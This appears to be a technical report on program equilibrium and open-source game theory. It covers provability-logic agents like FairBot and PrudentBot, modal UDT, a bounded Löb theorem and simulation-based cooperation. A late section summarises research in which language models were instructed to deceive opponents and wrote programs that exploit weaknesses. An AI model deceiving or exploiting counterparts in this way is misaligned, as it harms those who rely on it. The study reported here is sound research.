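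Three more agents are needed for the examples. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Writing X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y", its formula is

PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot)).

By the deduction theorem, the second half expresses the test in PA+1. The formulas give these results, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

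| Match | Agent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot against FairBot** | First FairBot | C | C | C |
| | Second FairBot | C | C | C |
| **FairBot against DefectBot** | FairBot | C | D | D |
| | DefectBot | D | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against CooperateBot** | PrudentBot | C | C | D |
| | CooperateBot | C | C | C |
| **PrudentBot against FairBot** | PrudentBot | C | C | C |
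| | FairBot | C | C | C |

Two FairBots cooperate at level 0 because every □ is true there. At each later level, both have cooperated at all lower levels, so they cooperate again. Slepnev first proved this result, using Löb's theorem:

1. PA proves □q → p and □p → q, from the two programs.
2. So PA proves (□p ∧ □q) → (p ∧ q).
3. A proof of "p and q" gives a proof of each, so PA proves □(p ∧ q) → (p ∧ q).
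4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves p ∧ q.

Two FairBots both cooperate, rather than both defect, because each needs a proof of the other's cooperation to cooperate. By the same argument, two agents that instead needed a proof of the other's defection to defect would both defect.

Against DefectBot, FairBot's formula becomes □⊥, which is true only at level 0. FairBot therefore defects, which PA+1 can prove but PA alone cannot.

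Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's first test always succeeds. Its second test becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which simplifies to □□⊥ and is true only at levels 0 and 1. PrudentBot takes the same action at both levels, but the boxed formula □⊥ is true at level 0 and false at level 1, so the calculation has not yet settled.

When PrudentBot meets FairBot, its second test checks whether PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 does prove this, so the test succeeds at every level, leaving the same pair of formulas as for two FairBots. PrudentBot cooperates with itself for the same reason. If the second test used PA instead, two PrudentBots would defect against each other from level 1 onwards, because PA cannot prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

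### Unexploitable and robust cooperation

Barasz and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot are unexploitable if PA is sound, because they cooperate only after proving that the opponent will cooperate. So when two FairBots play each other, neither player can gain by switching to another program. A program that defects against FairBot makes FairBot defect too and earns 1, and one that cooperates earns at most 2. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses FairBot to illustrate an equilibrium between programs, more than a decade after *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

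An older agent, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, is also unexploitable. It cooperates only if the opponent's source code is identical to its own, so adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, code formulas as numbers in different ways, or reason in different theories. For example, a FairBot that reasons in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" cooperates with one that reasons in PA plus "PA is consistent", because both theories prove everything PA proves and the argument for cooperation needs only PA.

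This robustness extends to every modal agent. A modal agent's choice is given by a formula about what its opponent provably does, which may refer to how the opponent treats the agent itself and certain simpler modal agents. If PA proves that two opponents behave identically towards everyone, a modal agent treats them identically. CliqueBot can treat two such opponents differently, so it is not a modal agent.

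PrudentBot needs some test like the one involving DefectBot to cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. Suppose an agent considers only how the opponent treats it. If the agent and FairBot cooperate with each other, PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, and so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. FairBot then behaves towards the agent exactly as CooperateBot does, cooperating at every level, so the agent cannot tell the two apart and has to cooperate with CooperateBot as well.

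One might prefer FairBot for this reason, since defecting against an opponent that always cooperates seems unkind. Barasz and colleagues reply with the example of someone who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could "defect" by mutating and putting its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. That makes it a CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks they owe it to the virus to spread it. The example depends on the virus not predicting its host's choice. If it did, Barasz and colleagues say, one might well negotiate with it.

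They do not conclude that rational players will cooperate in real one-shot dilemmas. Their agents exchange source code with perfect reliability, and even those with limited proof searches may need impossibly long calculations.

### Why there is no best modal agent

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot. But no agent can do best against every program, because a program might cooperate with everyone except that agent. Considering only modal agents rules out such programs but leaves three other obstacles to a best agent.

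Modal agents can still reward and punish. If two of them behave differently towards some modal opponent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For instance, TrollBot cooperates with any agent that provably cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, which both defect against DefectBot.

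A comparison among modal agents can also miss serious weaknesses. JustBot cooperates with whoever provably cooperates with FairBot. Against modal agents, it always makes the same choice as FairBot, so none of them can exploit it. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code can defect against JustBot and still receive its cooperation.

The remaining obstacle is that some opponents defect for too long before their actions depend on what the other agent does. One example is WaitFairBot_K, which defects at levels 0 to *K* and after that cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated at every previous level from *K* onwards. Up to level *K*, it acts exactly like DefectBot. If *K* is large enough, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot is therefore already defecting by level *K*, and WaitFairBot_K never cooperates with it. WaitFairBot_K does cooperate with CooperateBot.

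Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot may be good enough against opponents one could expect to meet, since nobody would build a TrollBot except to make a point. They could not make this idea precise, and *Modal combat*, an introduction to the subject, also lists how to define optimality well as an open question.

### Modal UDT

The same method works for one agent and a world program. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Slepnev begins with an agent that has one yes-or-no action *a* and wants a statement *o* to be true. Its rule is

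a ↔ □(a → o).

In words, it acts if PA proves that acting would make *o* true. The outcome *o* may itself depend on *a*:

| What *o* is | Does the agent act? | Is *o* true? |
|---|---|---|
| Always true | Yes | Yes |
| Always false | No | No |
| True if the agent acts | Yes | Yes |
| True if the agent does not act | No | Yes |

The agent makes *o* true whenever it can, even though *a* and *o* are fixed sentences about numbers and neither could cause the other. Slepnev calls the relation between them logical causality. One commenter preferred to reserve this name for something more general, since the method only handles suppositions about the agent's own actions and not, for example, what would follow if π equaled 3.

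Modal UDT extends the rule to any finite number of actions and outcomes. A common version, like the procedure that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it finds that provably leads to the outcome being considered. If it finds none, it takes a default action. Each action is thus defined by a formula about outcomes, and each outcome by a formula about actions. In the agent's formulas, every reference to an outcome must be inside □, because the agent can only reason about the world. The world's formulas can refer to actions directly, because the world can run the agent. Substituting one set of formulas into the other gives a system to which the fixed-point theorem applies, so every such problem has a definite result.

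Newcomb's problem has four conceivable outcomes, which are $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and nothing. Suppose the agent considers taking one box before it considers taking both. In the first row below, the predictor runs the agent. In the second, the predictor fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent takes one box. Both rows are calculated from the formulas.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and above |
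|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictor runs the agent** | one | both | one | one | one |
| **Predictor searches for a proof** | one | both | both | one | default |

With the first predictor, the agent takes one box and gets the million. Its search starts with $1,001,000, which nobody can get here, so this first step has the same effect as the chicken rule. This is why the agent takes both boxes at level 1.

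With the second predictor, the agent falls back on its default. Because the agent takes both boxes at level 1, PA does not prove that it takes one, and the opaque box stays empty. The agent gets $1,000 if its default is to take both and nothing if its default is to take one. Researchers thought they had proved a different result for this problem on a whiteboard. They found the error in their proof only after a program they wrote to evaluate modal UDT gave a different answer.

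Modal UDT can sometimes prove what it will do without choosing worse as a result. If it considers the $10 bill first when choosing between $5 and $10, PA proves that it takes the $10. PA therefore also proves the spurious implication that taking the $5 would give it $10. This does no harm, because $10 is no more than the agent actually gets. A commenter on Slepnev's post observed that, in general, the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious implications.

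### When modal UDT is optimal

The second predictor rewards an agent for being provably a one-boxer, which is different from being one. A problem is extensional if the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes. For two agents with actions *a* and *b*, this means

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

where P(a) is the outcome for *a*. In a provably extensional problem, GL proves this formula. The predictor that looks for a proof violates it. Suppose one agent takes one box unconditionally and another takes one box if PA is consistent. Both in fact take one box, but PA can prove this only about the first.

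An optimality theorem from 2014 covers every provably extensional problem that one can write in GL. For each of them, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent, provided it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom. The proof is short:

1. Since the problem is extensional, each action leads to one particular outcome. Let φ state which outcome goes with which action.
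2. PA with φ therefore proves that the best action leads to the best available outcome. The agent will find this proof unless it stops earlier.
3. Suppose it stops earlier, at an action that provably leads to something better. It takes that action, and since PA and φ are true, it gets the better outcome.
4. But no agent can get anything better than the best available outcome. So the agent does not stop earlier at a better outcome, and it gets the best one.

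The result depends mostly on the axiom φ, which already specifies what each action leads to. Two later improvements make the result more informative. First, to do at least as well as a rival decision theory on a problem, the agent only has to be able to prove which action the rival would take and what the rival would get, not what every action leads to. Second, the agent can use PA+*n* instead of an axiom written for the problem, so only the number *n* has to be chosen. Every statement without variables in GL has a constant value from some level onward, so PA+*n* proves all the relevant facts once *n* is large enough.

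### "Evil" problems

No single *n* is enough for every problem. For any decision theory T that one can write in GL, there is an "evil" problem where agents get the second-best outcome if they take the action T would take in that same problem, and the best outcome if they do anything else. T necessarily gets the second-best outcome, though even a very simple agent can get the best one.

Evil problems are provably extensional. T's action on the problem is a fixed fact, so the outcome depends only on whether an agent takes that action. The optimality theorem therefore applies to evil problems. The two are consistent because the theorem allows a different axiom for each problem, whereas an evil problem targets an agent whose axioms are already fixed.

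The following calculation, which is a reconstruction, shows how this works with two actions. Let T be modal UDT with PA. It takes action 1 at level 0, action 2 at level 1, and action 1 from level 2 onwards, as it did with the first of the two predictors. So it takes action 1 and gets the second-best outcome. PA cannot prove that T takes action 1, because that is false at level 1, but PA+2 can. Modal UDT with PA+2 therefore proves that action 2 gives the best outcome and takes it, although this agent also has an evil problem of its own.

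A critic thought that these problems do not show much, because they contain a question just slightly too hard for the targeted agent, and a rival that can think for longer unsurprisingly does better. The targeted agent could do equally well if it learned what its rival would do, which is the idea behind the improvement involving rivals. The objection seems fair as a defence of modal UDT's way of choosing, but it leaves open how an agent should decide how much to assume before it knows which problem it will face.

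### A finite formula for an endless regress

When two FairBots play each other, the first cooperates if PA proves that the second cooperates, which happens if PA proves that PA proves that the first cooperates, and so on. A list of these beliefs about beliefs would never end, but the two formulas p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p describe all of them. Evaluating the formulas level by level shows that they have only one solution.

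This also makes part of Nesov's proposal precise, though nobody developed modal agents for that purpose. FairBot's formula takes the opponent as an input. It reduces to □⊥ when the opponent is DefectBot and to ⊤ when the opponent is another FairBot. The resulting formula determines what FairBot does and which theories can prove that it does so.

The restricted language also makes it possible to check whether two descriptions agree, because a procedure can decide whether any two formulas of GL are equivalent, which is impossible for programs in general. *A primer on provability logic* warns that this can be difficult in the worst case because the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. But a match has no variables left once both agents are known, so evaluating it level by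 level is quick. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues describe a program that does this efficiently in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*.

#### Observations

A modal agent's only input is its opponent, and modal UDT has no input. Neither learns anything during the game. One could give modal UDT a separate set of formulas for each possible observation, but that would bring back the giant lookup table.

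#### Probability

Modal agents are deterministic, which is a serious disadvantage in some games. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if they match while the other wins if they don't. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that there is no equilibrium when the players submit modal agents, even if they pick their agents at random. Every modal agent's behaviour eventually stops changing from one level to the next, so an opponent that counters, at each level, what the agent did one level below will beat it once it has settled. If the opponent stops adjusting at a high enough level, it is itself a modal agent, and it still beats every agent in a finite set chosen in advance. That set can include almost everything the other player is likely to pick, so the opponent can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If the agents themselves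 can randomise, the game has its usual equilibrium, in which each player shows heads half the time.

However, picking modal agents at random can help players coordinate. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma pays 10 instead of 3 for defecting against a cooperator. Two PrudentBots still get 2 each. Players who randomise independently in the ordinary game can average at most about 3.29 each, by cooperating with probability 4/7. If they randomise over modal agents instead, they can average 5 each, because the agents can use each other's formulas to settle who defects and who cooperates. An equilibrium can achieve this, but it requires the players to use agents of unlimited complexity. One commenter on this work thought modal agents were becoming outdated and logical inductors were a better way to study decision theory.

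#### Computing cost

Evaluating a match by levels shows what the agents would do without following their own procedure. The agents themselves need an oracle for provability, which LaVictoire and colleagues regard as a simplification because their methods also have versions for proofs of limited length. The formulas do not show how long those proofs are, so two agents with the same formula may take very different amounts of time to reach the same decision.

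## Program equilibrium with limited computation

No computer can run FairBot as the previous section defined it, because a search through proofs of every length may never end. To be sure of returning an answer, a program can instead compare its opponent's code with its own, look for a proof up to a fixed length, or run the opponent's code to see what it does.

Preston McAfee wrote about games between programs in 1984 and J. V. Howard did so in 1988, but Moshe Tennenholtz gave the standard definition in 2004. Each player submits a program, every program receives the source code of the others, and each program's output is its player's action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player would gain by submitting a different one.

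Letting programs read each other's code adds equilibria without removing the old ones. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two fixed actions are in equilibrium in the original game, then programs that always take those actions are in equilibrium too. Two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma.

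| | Comparing code | Searching for a proof | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | The opponent's exact text | The opponent's text and a proof system | A copy of the opponent that runs |
| **Procedure** | Check whether the text matches | Check every proof up to a fixed length | Run the opponent and copy its action, with a small chance of acting at once |
| **Cooperates with** | Exact copies | Programs it can prove cooperative | Programs that cooperate when it runs them |
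| **Main weakness** | A single changed character | Proofs may be very long or hard to find | Opponents that randomise |

### Comparing code

CliqueBot, which the previous section mentioned, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It can use quining to get its own text:

```
def clique_bot(opponent_code):
    if opponent_code == my_code:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who submits any other program faces an opponent that defects, and so gets at most 1. Neither player can therefore gain by switching. Each CliqueBot makes only one comparison, between its opponent's source code and its own.

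Tennenholtz showed that the same method can support many other outcomes. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can limit that player to, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. He proved that, for programs that are sure to halt, program equilibria can achieve exactly those combinations of payoffs that give every player at least their minimax payoff and that players could get by choosing their strategies independently, possibly at random. Game theorists call results of this type folk theorems.

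To achieve a given combination, every program contains the agreed programs and strategies. Each program plays its own part if the other players have submitted the agreed programs. If one player has submitted a different program, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff. The agreement can be unfair. For example, if the first player's program always cooperates and the second player's program defects half the time, the first player gets 1 on average and the second gets 2.5. Neither can do better by submitting a different program, because the opponent's program would then defect every time.

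Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a CliqueBot written in C++ and one written in Python defect against each other. The players therefore need to agree on one text in advance. If two people who both want to cooperate write their CliqueBots separately, the programs will almost certainly defect. Comparing the programs' behavior instead of their text would avoid this, but there is no general method for determining whether two programs always behave the same way.

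### Searching for proofs of limited length

Critch's bounded version of FairBot has a number *k* that limits the length of the proofs it considers:

```
def fairbot(k, opponent):
    for proof in all_proofs(max_characters=k):
        if proof.shows("opponent cooperates with fairbot(k)"):
            return "C"
    return "D"
```

This program always stops. It still defects against DefectBot, and it cooperates with CooperateBot once *k* is large enough to allow the short proof that CooperateBot cooperates.

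Two unbounded FairBots cooperate with each other, and two copies with a limit *k* on their proof search also cooperate if *k* is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the bounded copies would do. All of them either answered at first that both copies would run out of proofs and defect, or reached the right answer by an invalid argument.

Löb's theorem is not enough to show this, because it guarantees only that a proof exists, and the proof might be longer than *k*. Critch therefore proved a version that tracks length. Write □ₖA for "A has a proof of at most *k* characters in the system S". Critch counts characters instead of lines, since a three-line proof is no use if its first line is too long for any computer to store. He assumes the following about S:

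- It can represent every computable function.
- It can write a number *k* with a multiple of log *k* symbols, as binary notation does.
- Its proofs can introduce abbreviations.
- If a statement has a proof of *k* characters, S can prove that such a proof exists in at most E(*k*) characters, and S knows this about itself.

The function E measures how much longer a proof becomes when S describes and checks it. Critch expected E(*k*) to be roughly proportional to *k* in practical theorem provers.

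**Bounded Löb theorem.** Let P(k) be a statement about a number *k*, and let *f* be a computable function that eventually outgrows E(*c* log *k*) for every constant *c*. If S proves that □_f(k) P(k) → P(k) for every *k*, then there is a number k̂ such that S proves P(k) for every *k* above k̂.

For FairBot, P(k) is "FairBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy" and f(k) = *k*. The condition holds because if P(k) has a proof of at most *k* characters, both copies find it and cooperate. The proof of the theorem resembles the proof of Löb's theorem, but it also has to keep every intermediate proof within a limit. If E(*k*) is proportional to *k*, the limits *s* = (log *k*)² and *t* = (log *k*)³ work:

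1. By a version of the diagonal lemma there is a formula L(k) such that S proves L(k) ↔ (□ₛL(k) → P(k)) for every *k*.
2. Suppose □ₛL(k). Then S has a proof of L(k), and with a multiple of log *k* more characters it has a proof of □ₛL(k) → P(k).
3. S can also prove □ₛL(k) itself, in at most *t* characters if *k* is large.
4. Joining these gives a proof of P(k) with about *s* + *t* + *c* log *k* characters. For large *k* this is less than *k*, so □ₖP(k).
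5. By the condition of the theorem, P(k) follows.
6. So for every large *k*, S proves □ₛL(k) → P(k), which is equivalent to L(k). A single proof covers all these values of *k*.
7. Applying that proof to a particular *k* takes only a multiple of log *k* extra characters, which is less than *s* for large *k*. So S proves □ₛL(k).
8. By step 6, S proves P(k).

The seventh step is decisive because the general proof has a fixed length, and only the space needed to write *k* grows. If *k* is 10¹⁰⁰, for example, it has only 333 binary digits, while the search covers proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters. One proof with *k* left as a variable works for FairBots with any sufficiently large limit. This is a fairly exact example of what Nesov described in 2009, a general proof that becomes a specific one when its variable receives a value, though Critch did not draw the connection.

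Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs. He calls a program fair if S proves that it cooperates whenever there is a proof, within the program's limit, that its opponent cooperates. The limit must increase with the length of the opponent's code, because any statement about the opponent has to include that code. If the limit increases fast enough, any two fair programs cooperate once their values of *k* are both large enough, whatever else is in their code.

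He also uses FairBot to question causal reasoning about decisions. No program can defect against a FairBot and receive its cooperation. Yet if two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, neither output can affect the other, so either FairBot would seem to gain by printing "defect".

### How long the proofs have to be

The theorem guarantees that k̂ exists but does not give its value. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, poses as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of P might need if □P → P has a proof of *k* symbols. Programmers could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants to decide how large a search to allow. Levine suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak proof system, and tabulating the smallest *k* at which the programs cooperate.

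For a specific system, Levine asks mathematicians first to establish the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires, then to find k̂ with a "repaired cooperation argument". "Internal domination" probably refers to step 4, where the reasoning takes place inside S. S itself must therefore prove that the combined length eventually stays below f(k), whereas Critch assumes only that it does. This is easy to prove when f(k) = *k*, but one computable function can outgrow another without S being able to prove it.

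Levine does not explain the repair in the statement of the problem. One step of Critch's argument about pairs of different programs needs tightening. He gives a rule for going from a proof that every *m* has a property to a proof that a particular *m* has it. He states the rule only for things proved in S, but applies it to a proof whose existence he has only assumed. This gap looks easy to close, because adding a line to any given proof can be described in S, but it may not be the gap Levine had in mind.

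Neither point is still a reason to doubt the result for two identical FairBots. Duclaux and colleagues proved the bounded theorem with f(k) = *k* for one fully specified system, PA with two extra symbols for the actions, and the proof assistant Lean checked every step. They also replaced Critch's assumption about E, that checking a proof makes it longer by at most a constant factor, with a proof that the new length is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the old one.

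This weaker bound is enough because the argument only requires checking proofs that are very short compared with *k*. If *t* were (log *k*)³³ instead of (log *k*)³ in the steps above, *k* would still overtake it, but with logarithms to base 2, only when *k* reaches about 10⁸⁰. A more careful choice of limits would greatly reduce this number, but the example suggests that a proof that k̂ exists may be of little help to anyone who wants to run the programs.

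#### Proving that a search fails

Proof length causes a further problem for agents like PrudentBot, which has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. If the opponent is a FairBot, this means proving that the FairBot's search fails. A search through proofs of up to *k* characters can fail even though no proof of that length shows that it fails. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof of up to *k* characters that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If S is sound, there is no such proof, so the program defects. But if S could always prove within the same limit that a failed search fails, it would also have a short proof that this program defects, and the program would have found that proof and cooperated.

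Nobody knows how long such explanations usually have to be. The question is related to the open problem of how many symbols S needs to prove that no proof of up to *n* symbols leads to a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues define a PrudentBot that uses the same limit *k* for both of its tests. Whether it cooperates with FairBot or a copy of itself depends on the answer to this problem. The unbounded PrudentBot avoids this difficulty by using the stronger theory PA+1 for its second test.

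Duclaux and colleagues settled one match that earlier researchers had left open. CupodBot is FairBot with the actions swapped: it defects if it proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Their proof system treats the symbols for the two actions symmetrically, so swapping them turns any proof into another proof of the same length. Swapping the actions in a match between FairBot and CupodBot gives the same match with the players reversed, so the two must take opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for every *k*.

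### Simulating the opponent

A proof-based program may be unable to prove anything useful about an opponent such as a large neural network, but it may still be able to run it. Two programs that simply run each other never stop, however. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem with a program that sometimes cooperates without looking:

```
def grounded_fairbot(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
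        return "C"
    return opponent(grounded_fairbot)
```

A program can cooperate immediately with probability ε and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's action. When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each program ends the chain with probability ε, so the chance that the chain continues after *n* simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0. On average a chain contains 1/ε runs, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last program cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate.

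The following calculation shows for which ε neither player can gain by submitting another program. With the payoffs used here, a player gets 1, plus 2 if the opponent cooperates, minus 1 for cooperating. Suppose a player submits a program that defects against Oesterheld's program with probability *d*. Oesterheld's program then defects with probability (1 − ε)*d*, because it simulates its opponent with probability 1 − ε and sees it defect with probability *d*. The player's average payoff is

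1 + 2[1 − (1 − ε)d] − (1 − d) = 2 − (1 − 2ε)d.

If ε is at most 1/2, no value of *d* gives more than 2, and the two programs are in equilibrium. If ε is larger, always defecting earns 1 + 2ε, which is more than 2. A smaller ε lowers the payoff from defecting but makes the simulations longer.

#### Opponents that randomise

Simulation shows what an opponent does in one run, and an opponent that uses random numbers may do something else in the real game. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example in which a player has $3 and can keep it or send it to a second player. The money doubles if sent, and the second player can then keep all $6 or return $4.

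Suppose the first player's program simulates the second player's once and sends the money if the simulated program returns $4. A second program that returns $4 with probability *x* earns *x*(6 − 4*x*) on average. The best *x* is 3/4, which earns $2.25, compared with $2 for always returning $4. If the first program instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to return $4, the second program earns *x*²(6 − 4*x*) on average, and its best choice is to return $4 every time. The second program never simulates another program, so the extra simulation can't start an endless chain of simulations.

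With three players, Oesterheld's programs might never halt if each simulated both of the others. Each run would lead to 2(1 − ε) further runs on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.1, the simulations would go on forever with probability 8/9. Simulating just one opponent, picked at random, avoids the endless simulation but may not reveal whom to punish, because an opponent that defects in the simulation may just be punishing the third player.

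Cooper and colleagues coordinate the simulations with a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program reads the sequence until it finds a number below ε. If that is the first number, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, itself included, on versions of the sequence with one or more numbers removed from the start. The simulated programs reach the number below ε sooner, so each has fewer steps left to simulate. The results form a history like that of a repeated game, and the program responds to the whole history. Many of the simulations are identical, so storing their results keeps the average running time polynomial in 1/ε.

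The payoffs this can achieve depend on whether the programs share a sequence of random numbers. If they all read the same sequence, they can achieve any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff, including payoffs that require players to coordinate their random choices. If each program has its own sequence, this is not true in general.

The counterexample has three pirates sharing 30 pieces of gold. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one or two pirates defect, each defector takes 14 and the rest get nothing, unless two pirates hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Any two pirates can hold the third to at most 9, so Tennenholtz's theorem allows an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates.

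Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, and uses its random numbers so that all the simulations in one opponent's calculation show the same action. Each of the other two programs then detects the defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of what the first pirate actually does. If they respond to a detected defection by hiring lawyers, they often fail to do so together, and the first pirate gets 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting, the first pirate gets about 10.66. Both are more than 10, so cooperation is not an equilibrium.

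Cooper and colleagues prove that no other simulation-based program can sustain full cooperation here either, as long as it learns about its opponents only by running them and does not punish them by running forever. Simulation with private randomness therefore cannot achieve everything that comparing code can. It does work in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects of the players' actions, as in this report's version of the prisoner's dilemma. For other games, it is still unknown exactly which payoffs simulation can achieve.

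### Incomplete information about the opponent

So far, each program has been able to read or run its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that receive only a belief, meaning a probability for each program the opponent might have submitted. This belief depends on the program the opponent actually submitted but may not identify it.

A player has undetectable deviations if it can always switch to a program that takes a different action but looks the same to the opponent. If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which they don't randomise between programs lead to the same outcomes as the equilibria of the original game, because neither player can respond to a change it can't detect. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect. This problem also arises when a player tests the opponent's program as a black box, if the program can distinguish tests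 from the real game, since it can cooperate in every test and defect in the real game.

A player may also know something that isn't in the code, such as how much a deal is worth. In 2022 Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton introduced programs that take this private information as an input and can reveal it conditionally. Suppose Zoe is selling a hen. A good layer is worth 7 to her and 10 to a buyer, and a poor one is worth 1 to her and 2 to a buyer. The buyer thinks both kinds are equally likely and so would pay at most 6. Zoe therefore won't sell a good layer, though both of them would gain from a sale at a price between 7 and 10.

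If she simply proves that the hen is a good layer, the buyer can offer barely more than 7 and keep almost all of the gain. Her program can do better by checking the buyer's program first:

```
def zoe(hen, buyer):
    if pays_fair_price(buyer):
        return reveal(hen)
    return "no comment"
```

If a fair price for a good layer is 8.50, Zoe and the buyer each gain 1.50. The hen and the figures are a reconstruction. The buyer can read all of this code without learning which kind of hen Zoe has, because it shows only what she would reveal for each kind. In the terms of the 2009 proposal, she publishes the parameterised program and keeps the value of one input private.

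DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem for such games. It gives conditions under which the players can reach an outcome that can't be improved for one player without harming another, even once everyone's information is known. They also described programs that approximate these equilibria. The method requires that players can prove what they reveal, since no one could rely on Zoe's disclosure if her program could present a poor layer as a good one.

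### Programs written by language models

The programs above are a few lines long, and their designers worked out by hand what they would do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read and write longer ones. They first gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. When they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, its accuracy fell only to 84.2%. The models made more mistakes about strategies that use random numbers.

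In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each copy wrote a new program after seeing the opponent's previous one, and the programs then played ten rounds of a game. The researchers repeated every pairing ten times. In the prisoner's dilemma, players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. In a second game, players moved around a grid collecting coins. A player got 1 point for collecting any coin, but the opponent lost 2 points if the coin was the opponent's colour.

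Some models had instructions to earn as much as possible, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting their opponents, and some to deceive when it would help. All three types generally earned most against the cooperative type. The deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents, although they wrote more programs designed to exploit a weakness.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated how the proportions of the three types would change if the more successful types became more common. In the coin game, the models that simply maximised their earnings took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were both stable.

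These results are only limited evidence about program equilibrium. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models moved towards simple strategies similar to tit-for-tat, which can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without reading any code. The population calculation also compares only three types of model, whereas a program equilibrium requires that no player could gain by submitting any other program.

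*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses language models to search for better replies more systematically. A model writes a program in response to the opponent's code, then revises it based on the program's reward and whether it passed tests for programming errors. The method solved several simple coordination games and a task in which agents must collect food together on a grid. The policies are written as code so that agents can read each other's, because an agent can't interpret the millions of numbers in another agent's neural network.

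### Programs with continuous parameters

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, keep the numbers and let each player's behaviour depend on the other's. In their simplest model, player *i* chooses a number θᵢ between −B and B, and cooperates with probability

σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θⱼ is the opponent's number, and γ measures how strongly each player responds to it. If γ is 0, the players cannot respond to each other. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own number in whichever direction increases its payoff.

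When both numbers are near 0, a small increase in θᵢ raises player *i*'s own probability of cooperating by a quarter of the increase, and the opponent's by γ/4 of it. Cooperating costs 1 and the opponent's cooperation is worth 2, so the increase pays off if 2γ is greater than 1. The players therefore move towards cooperation if γ is above 1/2 and towards defection if it is below. Oesterheld's program gives nearly the same condition, since it responds to its opponent with strength 1 − ε, which must be at least 1/2. For a game that pays R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector, the threshold is

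γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S),

provided that the denominator is positive.

This condition describes only which way the players move at first, and doesn't guarantee that full cooperation is an equilibrium. For example, suppose γ is 0.6 and B is 5, and both players have reached 5, where each gets almost exactly 2. If one player switches to −5, that player cooperates about 12% of the time while the opponent cooperates about 88% of the time, and the switching player's payoff rises to about 2.64. Todorov and colleagues therefore use a separate test, under which full cooperation is an equilibrium if a player's payoff never falls as that player's number increases from −B to B while the opponent's stays at B. With these payoffs, γ = 1 passes the test.

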